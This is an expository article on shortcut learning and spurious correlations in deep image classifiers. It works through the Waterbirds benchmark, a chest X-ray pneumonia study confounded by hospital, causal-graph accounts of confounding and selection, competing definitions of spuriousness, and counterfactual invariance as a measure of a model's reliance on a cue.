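# Spurious correlation and confounding in deep image classifiers: how reliance on shortcuts is defined and measured

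## Image classifiers that use the wrong cue

A deep image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a label, such as the kind of bird in a photograph or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. It can score well by using a cue that merely correlates with the label in its training images, such as the water behind a duck, the make of the scanner or the sex of the patient. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes errors, sometimes many, on images where the correlation doesn't hold.

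### Why ordinary testing misses shortcuts

A network of this kind computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers run small batches of labelled images through it. A loss function measures the mismatch between output and label as a single number, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that number. After thousands of repetitions, the average error over the training set is small. Researchers call this procedure empirical risk minimisation, or more plainly, ordinary training. The loss depends only on how well the network's outputs match the labels, not on how the network arrives at them.

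Developers then test the network on images it has not seen, usually by splitting one collection at random into a training part and a test part. This detects a network that has only memorised its training images, but not one that uses a shortcut, because a random split copies the collection's correlations into both parts. If nine in ten ducks are swimming in the training photographs, about nine in ten are swimming in the test photographs too, and a network that detects water scores well on both. A larger test set from the same source doesn't help, because it only measures the same inflated accuracy more precisely.

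In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so the test score cannot show which one the network uses. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use position. Nothing in its training data indicated that shape was the intended cue.

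### Waterbirds

Real photographs are messier than stars and moons, and it is often hard to say which cue goes with which label, or how closely. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore built a data set in which they set the correlation themselves. They cut birds out of the photographs in a well-known collection of bird species and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the resulting counts, which add up to 4,795 images:

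| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(A few of the labels are wrong: *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces two landbird species among the waterbirds to a text search for "tern" that also matches "Western".)

X is the image, Y is its label, Z is its background, and f(X) is the network's prediction. A group is all images with the same Y and Z, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each cell of the table. An image is aligned if it has the background that usually accompanies its label in the training data. The 4,555 aligned images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. The other 240, which show landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, are conflicting.

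Now take a rule that ignores the bird and reads only the background. On images in the training proportions it is right 95% of the time. In both conflicting groups it is wrong every time. Average accuracy hides this almost completely, and for that reason Sagawa and others also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, z) of P( f(X) = y | Y = y, Z = z )

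This accuracy is zero for the background rule and 100% for a rule that always recognises the bird. Estimating it with any precision requires enough conflicting images, so the Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *SAGE* (2026) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background.

Trained networks fall between the two extremes. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a common network design, pretrained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and 60.0% in the worst group. It made no errors on the training images, not even on the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the conflicting training images without becoming reliable on new ones. The average was also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. After a single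 pass through the training data, the average was 93.8%, only a few points lower, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

Reported accuracy on the same data set varies with the details of training and scoring. With ordinary training, Roder and Schweighofer obtained 74.9% accuracy in the worst group and 93.6% overall, counting every test image equally. They also trained without the 240 conflicting images, which made up a twentieth of the training set and were the only ones in which the background did not match the bird. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% and overall accuracy to 68.4%.

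A classifier that scores low on one group where the cue conflicts with the label usually scores low on the other such group too. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports accuracies of 97.6%, 70.5%, 77.0% and 98.2% for a model that classifies images using recognisable concepts. If the groups are in the usual order, which matches the table above read row by row, the two low figures are for the two conflicting groups.

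### A pneumonia classifier and its hospitals

The best-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays with a pneumonia label was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

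A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

The same network's AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images was higher than its AUC on the images from either source alone, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. This happened because an AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative image. About 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from the NIH, so most random pairs had a positive image from Mount Sinai and a negative one from the NIH. Ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images puts all of those pairs in the right order, whatever the lungs look like. Zech and colleagues found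 that ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One of its strongest signals was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. The token was not essential, though. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each sufficient on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

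Later accounts tend to confuse the network trained to detect pneumonia with the one trained to identify the hospital. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for instance, describes pneumonia classifiers that rely on the metal tokens instead of the signs of disease. However, the reliance on the tokens was found in the hospital network. That finding shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but it doesn't show that the pneumonia classifier used it.

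An experiment that changed the correlation gives better evidence that the classifier uses the cue. The researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
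| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of the disease, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the score at the training hospitals and the lower the score in Indiana. The rise at the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a cue.

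The Indiana scores are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because only 39 of the Indiana images were positive. The 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730, and the one around 0.732 from 0.645 to 0.819. In the main comparison, the network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore looks more like the result of an inflated score at the training hospitals than a failure to learn about pneumonia. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily the labelling software counted a case as positive, and the researchers could not fully separate these influences.

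### What to call it

In the most widely used definition, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to more demanding conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from two other kinds of rule that fit the training data. Overfitted rules fail even on new data from the same source. Shortcuts work on such data but fail when conditions change, while the intended rule keeps working. The rule learned by the star-and-moon network and the background rule in Waterbirds are both clear examples of shortcuts.

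The problem has other names, partly because separate research communities discovered it independently. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities still mostly cite their own members. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' faces, so Clever Hans behaviour means getting the right answer from the wrong features. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates it with using a shortcut, but the older term can be broader. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) finds such behaviour in systems that look for unusual inputs, and attributes it less to the data than to the structure of the models. Dataset bias, by contrast, is any systematic way in which a dataset misrepresents the world, whether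 or not a model picks it up.

A cue is an attribute that is visible in the image, or can be inferred from it, but is not supposed to decide the prediction. The core feature is the part of the image that should decide it. A spurious correlation is a statistical association between cue and label that the classifier is not meant to use. It is a property of the data and may exist before a model is trained. Some spurious correlations come from the world, such as the association between ducks and water, and others come from how the images were collected. A shortcut is a cue that a trained model uses because of such a correlation, and reliance is the degree to which the model's predictions depend on the cue. Many machine-learning papers also call the cue a confounder, a word that in causal analysis means a common cause of two variables.

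### Two questions

All of these definitions depend on what the task is intended to do, and intentions differ. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the reasons that 287 papers gave for objecting to a correlation. The reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data in 126 papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 104, that using it could do harm in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53. (A paper could give several reasons.) Only 12 appealed to causes. A cue can be objectionable for one of these reasons but not another. For example, Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn to detect a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. That rule might work in hospitals everywhere, so a test on new hospitals would not expose it as a shortcut. It would still be useless in an emergency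 room, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no tube yet.

The figures above do not show how much a given model uses a given cue. A network that gets 60% in the worst group of Waterbirds may be relying on the background, or it may have seen too few waterbirds on land, or the birds in that group may be hard to recognise. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, a large model for images and text, without training it on Waterbirds and with an instruction to ignore the background. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group, but these scores do not show how much of the gap is due to the background and how much to the birds themselves.

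## What a confounder is in causal terms

In causal terms, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. A cue can also correlate with a label for other reasons, and the reason determines whether the correlation will hold in another hospital or with another camera.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct effect. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, define the arrow by intervention: A → B means that forcing A to take different values changes how likely the values of B are, with everything else held constant. In their example, a radiologist looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for a biopsy. Changing the scan could change the decision, but not the reverse, so the arrow runs from scan to decision. Determining this direction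 requires knowing how radiology works, because scans and decisions would be correlated in the data whichever way the arrow pointed.

Leaving out an arrow between two variables is also an assumption, and a strong one. It means that any correlation between them must come through other variables.

In a chain, A → B → C, the middle variable is a mediator. A and C correlate, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. Statisticians call looking only at such cases conditioning on B. In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause, and conditioning on it also removes the correlation between A and C. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent, but conditioning on B usually makes them correlated.

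### An unobserved common cause

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to stand. Z is the type of machine, Y is pneumonia, and X is the image. Severe illness, U, which the data set doesn't record, makes both the portable machine and pneumonia more likely, so the graph contains Z ← U → Y. It also contains Z → X and Y → X, because the machine and the disease both affect the image.

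Suppose 20% of the patients are severely ill. Of these, 90% get the portable machine and 30% have pneumonia. Among the other patients, 10% get the portable machine and 5% have pneumonia. Within each group, the choice of machine is independent of pneumonia. Overall, 22% of the patients on the portable machine have pneumonia, compared with 6% on the fixed one, even though the machine has no effect on anyone's lungs. Nobody recorded how ill each patient was, so a researcher can't compare equally ill patients, which would make the difference disappear.

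In a second hospital with the same rules, where only 2% of patients are severely ill, the two figures are 9% and 5%. A third hospital X-rays everyone in bed, so the machine used has no predictive value there. Pneumonia affects the lungs the same way in all three.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, build their theory on this contrast. They assume that the causal relations stay the same across settings, while the distribution of U, or the rule for including data, may change. They also hold the overall frequency of the label constant, because changing it would affect a model's error even without any spurious correlation.

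### A measured common cause

Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and changes how a brain looks on an MRI scan, so the visible signs of age correlate with the diagnosis. Medical data sets usually record age, so researchers can compare patients of the same age or give the model the patient's age together with the image. Castro and colleagues suggest the second option for studies that cover several hospitals with patients of different ages.

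Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, still treat age as legitimate information for a model here, because age is a real risk factor, the correlation will still exist in the clinic, and a model that had to disregard it would do worse. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* points out that a classifier that relies only on brain shrinkage, and so takes too little account of age, may do worse on younger adults with Alzheimer's and on healthy older people.

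Age can also affect the image through movement. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* describes evidence that people's movement in the scanner varies with age and leaves systematic traces in the recording. An MRI measure of brain ageing might therefore reflect little more than head motion. A scanner that corrects for movement might remove this link between age and the image, but the link between age and disease would remain.

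### Selection into the data set

Selection can create a correlation between two unrelated variables. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays. One patient in ten has pneumonia, one in twenty has a pacemaker (which is easy to see on an X-ray), and the two are independent. To balance the data set better, one researcher keeps all the pneumonia cases and a tenth of the others. A second researcher does the same but also keeps every patient with a pacemaker for a colleague's study.

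| | All patients | Filtered by pneumonia | Filtered by pneumonia and pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, pacemaker | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pneumonia, no pacemaker | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| No pneumonia, pacemaker | 450 | 45 | 450 |
| No pneumonia, no pacemaker | 8,550 | 855 | 855 |
| Pneumonia rate with a pacemaker | 10% | 53% | 10% |
| Pneumonia rate without a pacemaker | 10% | 53% | 53% |

Filtering by pneumonia alone raises the rate of the disease equally among patients with and without pacemakers. If the filter also selects for pacemakers, they become associated with healthy lungs in the filtered data. A classifier could then lower its training error by detecting pacemakers, but that rule would be useless for the hospital's ordinary patients.

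In the graph, inclusion in the data set is a variable S that both Y and Z affect (Y → S ← Z), which makes S a collider. Every image in the data set has S = 1, so the researcher has conditioned on S, perhaps without noticing. A data set with a different inclusion rule will have a different correlation between Y and Z, or none.

Selection in real data is often just as easy to overlook. Dermatologists usually take a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so images with biopsy results don't represent skin lesions in general. And patients appear in a dermatology data set only if they can get to a dermatologist. Jones and colleagues note that if access differs by race, race can correlate with disease in the data for that reason alone.

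Selection that depends only on the image is more benign. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* works through a simulated case in which a model predicts the volume of a tumour from CT scans, and someone has discarded the noisy scans. The mix of images changes, but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image, does not. (Such a filter can still make Y and Z correlate, if both affect how noisy a scan is. The right prediction for any particular scan stays the same.)

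Small data sets also contain correlations that arise by chance. These tend to shrink as the sample grows, whereas a correlation due to a selection rule persists as long as the rule stays in place.

### Effects of the cue on the label, and of the label on the cue

In some data sets the cue changes the label. Suppose dermatologists label photographs "benign" or "suspicious" by looking at them, and one camera makes every lesion look darker. The camera affects the appearance and the appearance affects the label, so the graph is Z → X → Y. If the clinic buys a new camera, the photographs will change, but the same dermatologists will presumably still call dark lesions suspicious, and a model that has learned how they label will still predict their labels, including the mistaken ones. With different dermatologists, the relation between image and label may change, which Castro and colleagues call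 annotation shift.

Veitch and colleagues work with text, where the same structure is common. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed product review, and readers may find it more helpful for that reason. Sentiment then affects the helpfulness votes through the review's content.

Sometimes the labelling depends on where an image comes from rather than on what it shows. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that labels X-rays from radiologists' reports and is more accurate in English than in Spanish. Location is then a common cause of the scanner's traces in the image and the errors in the label. Relabelling all the images consistently would remove the correlation, but collecting more data with the same labelling would not.

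The arrow can also run from the label to the cue, as it does from a collapsed lung to the chest tube that treats it. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, study the simplest version of this graph, in which one binary variable, A, causes another, B, and both shape the data. A model may then predict A from the traces of B. If an experimenter sets B by hand, B no longer depends on A, and a model that relies on B starts making errors. However, a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In their easiest simulated task, models trained in the ordinary way didn't rely on this shortcut until about 99% of the training examples had the natural link between A and B.

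### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Predicting an effect from its cause is called causal prediction, and predicting a cause from its effect is called anti-causal prediction. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) argues that anti-causal prediction is common in machine learning. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, and a digit classifier predicts the intended digit from the image.

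The difference matters when the data change. In the anti-causal case, P(X | Y), which describes how sevens look, doesn't depend on how often people write sevens. But a classifier estimates P(Y | X), which does. Suppose that at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 45% of people with pneumonia and 5% of people without it. If the shares of pneumonia labels in the data of Zech and colleagues (34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH) were the true rates of the disease, then by Bayes' rule a patient with this shadow would have an 82% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 10% chance at the NIH.

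Castro and colleagues suggest a thought experiment for telling whether a task is causal or anti-causal, which is to ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole could change a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, so predicting the verdict is causal. Predicting the outline that a radiologist draws around a brain tumour is causal for the same reason. Predicting the result of a biopsy of the mole is anti-causal, because editing the photograph would not change that result. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as on the image.

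In Waterbirds, the label comes from the species recorded for the original photograph. Pasting the bird in front of a lake didn't change its species, so the task is anti-causal.

### Dividing the image into three parts

Drawing a full graph for a photograph would mean listing everything in it that might matter. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing X according to its relations with Y and Z, without saying what the parts look like:

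- X_Z⊥ is the part that Z doesn't affect.
- X_Y⊥ is the part that doesn't cause Y or, in an anti-causal task, that Y doesn't cause. Z may affect it.
- X_Y∧Z is the part that is involved with both.

In the pneumonia example, suppose Z is the X-ray machine. The shadow's location belongs to X_Z⊥ because any machine would show it in the same lung. A marker that the machine prints in the corner belongs to X_Y⊥. The fine texture of the shadow belongs to X_Y∧Z because it depends on both the disease and the sharpness of the machine's images.

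A model will often use X_Y⊥ even though it has no causal connection with the label. For example, the printed marker identifies the machine, and which machine was used is correlated with pneumonia because of a common cause or selection.

In an anti-causal task, X_Y∧Z creates a further link between Y and Z. It is a collider, Y → X_Y∧Z ← Z, so Y and Z become correlated once its value is known, even if they were independent before. For example, a faint texture might mean mild pneumonia if the machine produces sharp images, or serious pneumonia if it produces blurry ones, so a radiologist would be right to consider which machine was used. Jones and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. They see no reason to stop a model from using the patient's sex in that case.

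With these parts, Veitch and colleagues can define a special case. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

P( Y | X, Z ) = P( Y | X_Z⊥, Z ).

The condition is that, among images with the same value of the cue, the part of the image that the cue doesn't affect contains all the information in the image that helps predict the label. Some of the paper's results about counterfactual invariance, the property that a prediction would stay the same if only the cue had been different, require this condition.

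Waterbirds meets the condition almost by construction. The background doesn't alter the bird in front of it, so among birds on water, the details of the water don't help identify the species. Natural photographs may not meet the condition, because water hides a swimming bird's feet and so the background affects which parts of the bird are visible. If the bill and plumage leave the species uncertain, webbed feet on a bird standing on land are useful evidence, but they aren't part of X_Z⊥.

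In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) propose a related criterion for a whole data set. A data set is unbiased if, once the visible effects of the disease are known, the features that reveal the patient's group do not help predict the label. A data set can fail this criterion because the disease is more common in one group, looks different in that group, or is labelled differently there.

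### Competing definitions, tried on the birds

The common-cause definition fits the bird example awkwardly because it makes the bird's own characteristics the confounder, and the classifier is supposed to use those characteristics. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* draws a causal graph for birds in nature in which a bird's body and abilities determine both where it lives and whether people count it as a waterbird. The background is just one of their effects. The Waterbirds benchmark lacks even this common cause, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds according to the labels. The arrow therefore runs directly from label to background.

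Machine learning uses the word "confounder" more loosely. Delzer and Bender, for example, give every image a "confounder label", which is 1 if an artefact such as a watermark is present and 0 if it isn't. This usage is harmless as long as readers don't take "confounder" to mean a common cause. *Navigating Shortcuts* recommends the word "shortcut" for this looser sense.

Medical imaging has a definition of a confounder that doesn't require a causal graph. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target differs between the training sample and the population where the model will be used. The paper concentrates on the case where the variable and the target are not associated in that population. *Measuring the effects of confounders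 in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) bases its Confounding Index, a score for how strongly a variable can mislead a classifier, on this definition.

Under this definition, whether the background is a confounder depends on the population. It is a confounder if the population is the Waterbirds test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. If the population is instead a set of nature photographs in which, as in the sample, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, the background isn't a confounder, even though a model that reads only the background would still misclassify every landbird at a lake. The definition is appealing because anyone with data from both the sample and the population can check it by counting, but someone has to specify the population first.

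In their formal set-up, Ferrari and colleagues also assume that a confounder has no causal effect on the label. The background meets this condition, because being near a lake doesn't make a bird a waterbird, but age in the Alzheimer's example does not, however unbalanced the ages in the training sample are. This is a little strange, since their introduction gives age as a typical confounder.

Sreekumar and Boddeti call a correlation spurious if it fails under "natural" changes in the data. They count chipped edges on a stop sign as a natural change, but not turning the sign green. A landbird at a lake is surely natural, so the correlation between bird type and background counts as spurious. The definition is unclear wherever it is unclear which changes are natural.

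*Navigating Shortcuts* defines a spurious correlation relative to the task, as any correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task, whatever its strength or origin. Such a correlation is world-induced if it exists in reality and sampling-induced if it comes from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The correlation between bird and background is world-induced in nature photographs and sampling-induced in the benchmark, where researchers introduced it deliberately. If the task were to recognise habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. This definition covers every case in this section, but it assumes that someone already knows which features are relevant.

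Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one label in the training set. Taken literally, the first condition excludes the background in the Waterbirds dataset, because the background is highly predictive of the label in the training set. Waterbirds appear in 23% of all training images but in 85% of those with a water background. Ye and colleagues presumably mean that a spurious attribute stops being predictive when the data change.

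*Navigating Shortcuts* objects to this definition because it leaves out perfect correlations, and the strength of a correlation shouldn't decide whether it is spurious. When Roder and Schweighofer trained without the conflicting bird images, each background occurred with only one label, so the background no longer met the second condition. Yet worst-group accuracy fell by more than half. This supports the objection, because the definition stopped applying as the problem got worse.

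*Probing the Probes* (2025), which is about the internal layers of networks, counts a feature as spurious if it is predictive of a concept "but not causally necessary for it". An image's background fits this definition, but so does the shadow on a lung X-ray, which is an effect of pneumonia and not a requirement for it. Read strictly, the definition would make the core feature spurious in many anti-causal tasks.

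### Is spuriousness a causal fact or a judgement?

Bell and Wang conclude from their survey that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user wants. In one of their arguments, the moon's phase determines both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, and neither affects the other. The correlation between them is spurious by the usual statistical definition, but it is stable, and someone who predicted the tides from the brightness of the sky might do fairly well.

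They make a similar point about a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in which an angler holds up a fish called a tench. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the possible labels include "tench" but not "angler". Requiring a correlation to hold in general does not help either, because none holds in every conceivable data set and somebody has to choose which data sets matter.

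Proponents of the causal approach reasonably accept most of this objection. Jones and colleagues separate the question of which causal paths connect the cue with the label from the question of which of those paths a model ought to use. They acknowledge that the second question is partly ethical. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining a setting without the bias and asking whether the path would still exist. Veitch and colleagues also leave it to the analyst to decide which associations are spurious.

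The two sides still disagree about whether the graph is worth drawing, and the causal side seems right. A classifier's purpose can make a correlation unwanted, but predicting when the correlation will break requires knowing what causes it, which the graph shows. A collapsed lung leads to treatment with a chest tube, so a classifier that relies on the tube will work only where treatment comes before the X-ray. Graphs also help in choosing a remedy. Rebalancing the data can help if a disease is more common in one group for reasons that won't apply where the classifier is used, but it won't correct labels that are wrong more often in one group.

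Data alone can't determine the causal graph. Jones and colleagues present their medical examples in pairs, one acceptable and one not, that look the same in the data. Age correlates with Alzheimer's because it raises the risk, whereas race may correlate with skin disease because of unequal access to clinics, but in both cases the data show only groups with different rates of disease. Jones and Glocker conclude that every metric of bias depends on causal assumptions, whether or not anyone states them. This includes worst-group accuracy. If a tumour is harder to see in one group's tissue, even the best possible classifier may do worse on that group without using any shortcut.

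## What it means for a network to rely on a shortcut

Researchers formally define a network's reliance on a cue in several ways. They may compare its predictions for the same patient or bird under different values of the cue, compare the function the network learned with the one it should have learned, or look only at images where the cue and the core feature indicate different labels. Under all of these definitions, a network that uses only the background in Waterbirds relies on a shortcut, but the definitions give different results for less extreme networks.

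### Counterfactual invariance

Take the hospital from the last section, where very ill patients usually get a portable X-ray machine. X(z) is the image that a patient would have had if the machine had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

except perhaps in cases with probability zero. Such a predictor uses only X_Z⊥, the part of the image that the cue doesn't affect. Strictly speaking, a predictor either has this property or lacks it, but the share of images whose prediction changes with the cue is a natural measure of degree.

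For Waterbirds, researchers can easily make X(z) by pasting the bird onto the other background. Hospitals don't have the X-ray that the other machine would have taken. Researchers can generate one with an image model, but as *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) acknowledges, this requires assuming no unobserved common causes, which is probably false for real data.

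Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of invariance, which they call a signature, that can be checked in ordinary data. The signature depends on the causal graph.

| Causal graph | If f is invariant, then |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal (the label affects the image) | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| Causal, with a common cause of Y and Z but no selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Causal, with selection but no common cause, and a purely spurious association | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

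An invariant predictor depends on the image only through X_Z⊥, so the proof only has to show when X_Z⊥ is independent of the cue. In an anti-causal task, the label affects X_Z⊥, and a common cause or a selection rule links the label to the cue. Every open path from the cue to X_Z⊥ therefore runs through the label, so conditioning on the label blocks all of them.

In a causal task, X_Z⊥ affects the label Y. With a common cause, the path from X_Z⊥ to the cue Z is X_Z⊥ → Y ← U → Z. The label is a collider on this path, so X_Z⊥ and the cue are independent unless one conditions on the label. With selection, the path is X_Z⊥ → Y → S ← Z. The data set already conditions on S, which opens the path, and conditioning on Y closes it. But conditioning on Y could open another path through X_Y∧Z, which the cue affects and which may also affect the label. The third row rules this out by requiring a purely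 spurious association.

The X-ray example, where 22% of patients on the portable machine and 6% on the fixed one have pneumonia, shows why conditioning on the label matters. Suppose a detector responds only to the shadow that appears in 45% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others, whichever machine they are on. It flags 14% of patients on the portable machine and 7% on the fixed one, so its predictions correlate with the machine even though it does not use the machine. Among patients with pneumonia, it flags 45% on each machine.

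Fairness research uses both conditions. If Z is a person's sex or race, demographic parity requires f(X) to be independent of Z, and equalised odds requires f(X) to be independent of Z among people with the same label. The two generally can't both hold, so a researcher who assumes the wrong causal graph will test for the wrong one.

### Why the signature is not enough

Researchers can check for the signature on an ordinary test set, for example by shuffling the cue among images with the same label. If the graph is right, a predictor that lacks the signature isn't invariant. Finding the signature doesn't rule out reliance on the cue, because the signature only has to hold on average over patients, while invariance has to hold for each patient.

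Suppose a network flags a patient when the image shows either the portable machine's printed marker or upward-sloping collarbones, but not both. Among both sick and healthy patients, half of those on each machine have such collarbones, so the network flags half of each group and its predictions are independent of the machine. Yet moving any patient to the other machine would reverse the prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023) use an abstract version of this example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* and prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a yes-or-no prediction would stay the same if the cue changed.

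Equal rates on two machines still limit how many predictions a change of machine can alter. If a detector flags 10% of patients on each machine, the flagged patients could be the same or entirely different, so changing the machine would alter between 0% and 20% of the predictions. Similarly, a detector that finds 95% of pneumonia cases on both machines misses 5% on each, so changing the machine can alter its prediction for at most 10% of those cases. Equal rates are therefore weak evidence of invariance for a poor classifier and much better evidence for an accurate one.

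The bound depends on the graph being complete. Suppose severe illness also makes the shadow easier to see, so that it appears in 60% of the severely ill pneumonia patients and 30% of the other pneumonia patients. The shadow detector is still invariant, but it now flags 58% of pneumonia patients on the portable machine and 34% on the fixed one, because sicker patients tend to be imaged on the portable machine. A network could equalize these rates by lowering its scores for portable images by the right amount, but it would then be relying on the machine. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that omitted common causes can break the link between signature and invariance.

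Their evidence on how well the two go together in practice comes from text. Starting from 100,000 clothing reviews, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to the words "the" and "and", and made the suffix correlate with the rating. They trained language models with a penalty for departing from the signature, then swapped the suffixes to test directly whether predictions depended on them. The swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal graph, and 2.8% at best with the mismatched penalty. A second experiment used unaltered reviews and tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the models for the anti-causal task more sensitive to this swap than ordinary training did.

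Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that if all variables are discrete and the cue affects every one of them, then in almost all causal models the only invariant predictor is a constant. Sex affects much of the body, so a network that was exactly invariant to sex might have to give every patient the same score. However, "almost all" refers to models whose probabilities have no special structure, and images have a lot of structure. In one of the paper's exceptions, the cue adds either 0 or 2 to a number, which never changes whether the number is odd. Similarly, a camera that darkens a photograph doesn't change the outline of the bird. The theorem is therefore a greater concern when the cue is sex or age than when it is a watermark.

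### What invariance guarantees when the correlation changes

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training remains the best invariant predictor in new settings where the correlation between cue and label differs. The theorem assumes that the causal relations and the label frequencies stay the same, and it covers two common loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy.

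Anti-causal tasks need no further condition, because the best invariant predictor estimates P(Y | X_Z⊥), which by Bayes' rule depends only on P(X_Z⊥ | Y) and P(Y), and neither changes. For causal tasks, the association must be purely spurious and must come from selection alone or from a common cause alone. If it comes from a common cause, the effects of X_Z⊥ and of the common cause on the label must also add up without interacting, because otherwise the same image feature could relate differently to the label in different hospitals.

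In experiments on real reviews, ordinary models lost accuracy steeply as the correlation between sentiment and label moved away from its training value, and in the causal task they fell below chance. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy as the correlation changed, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

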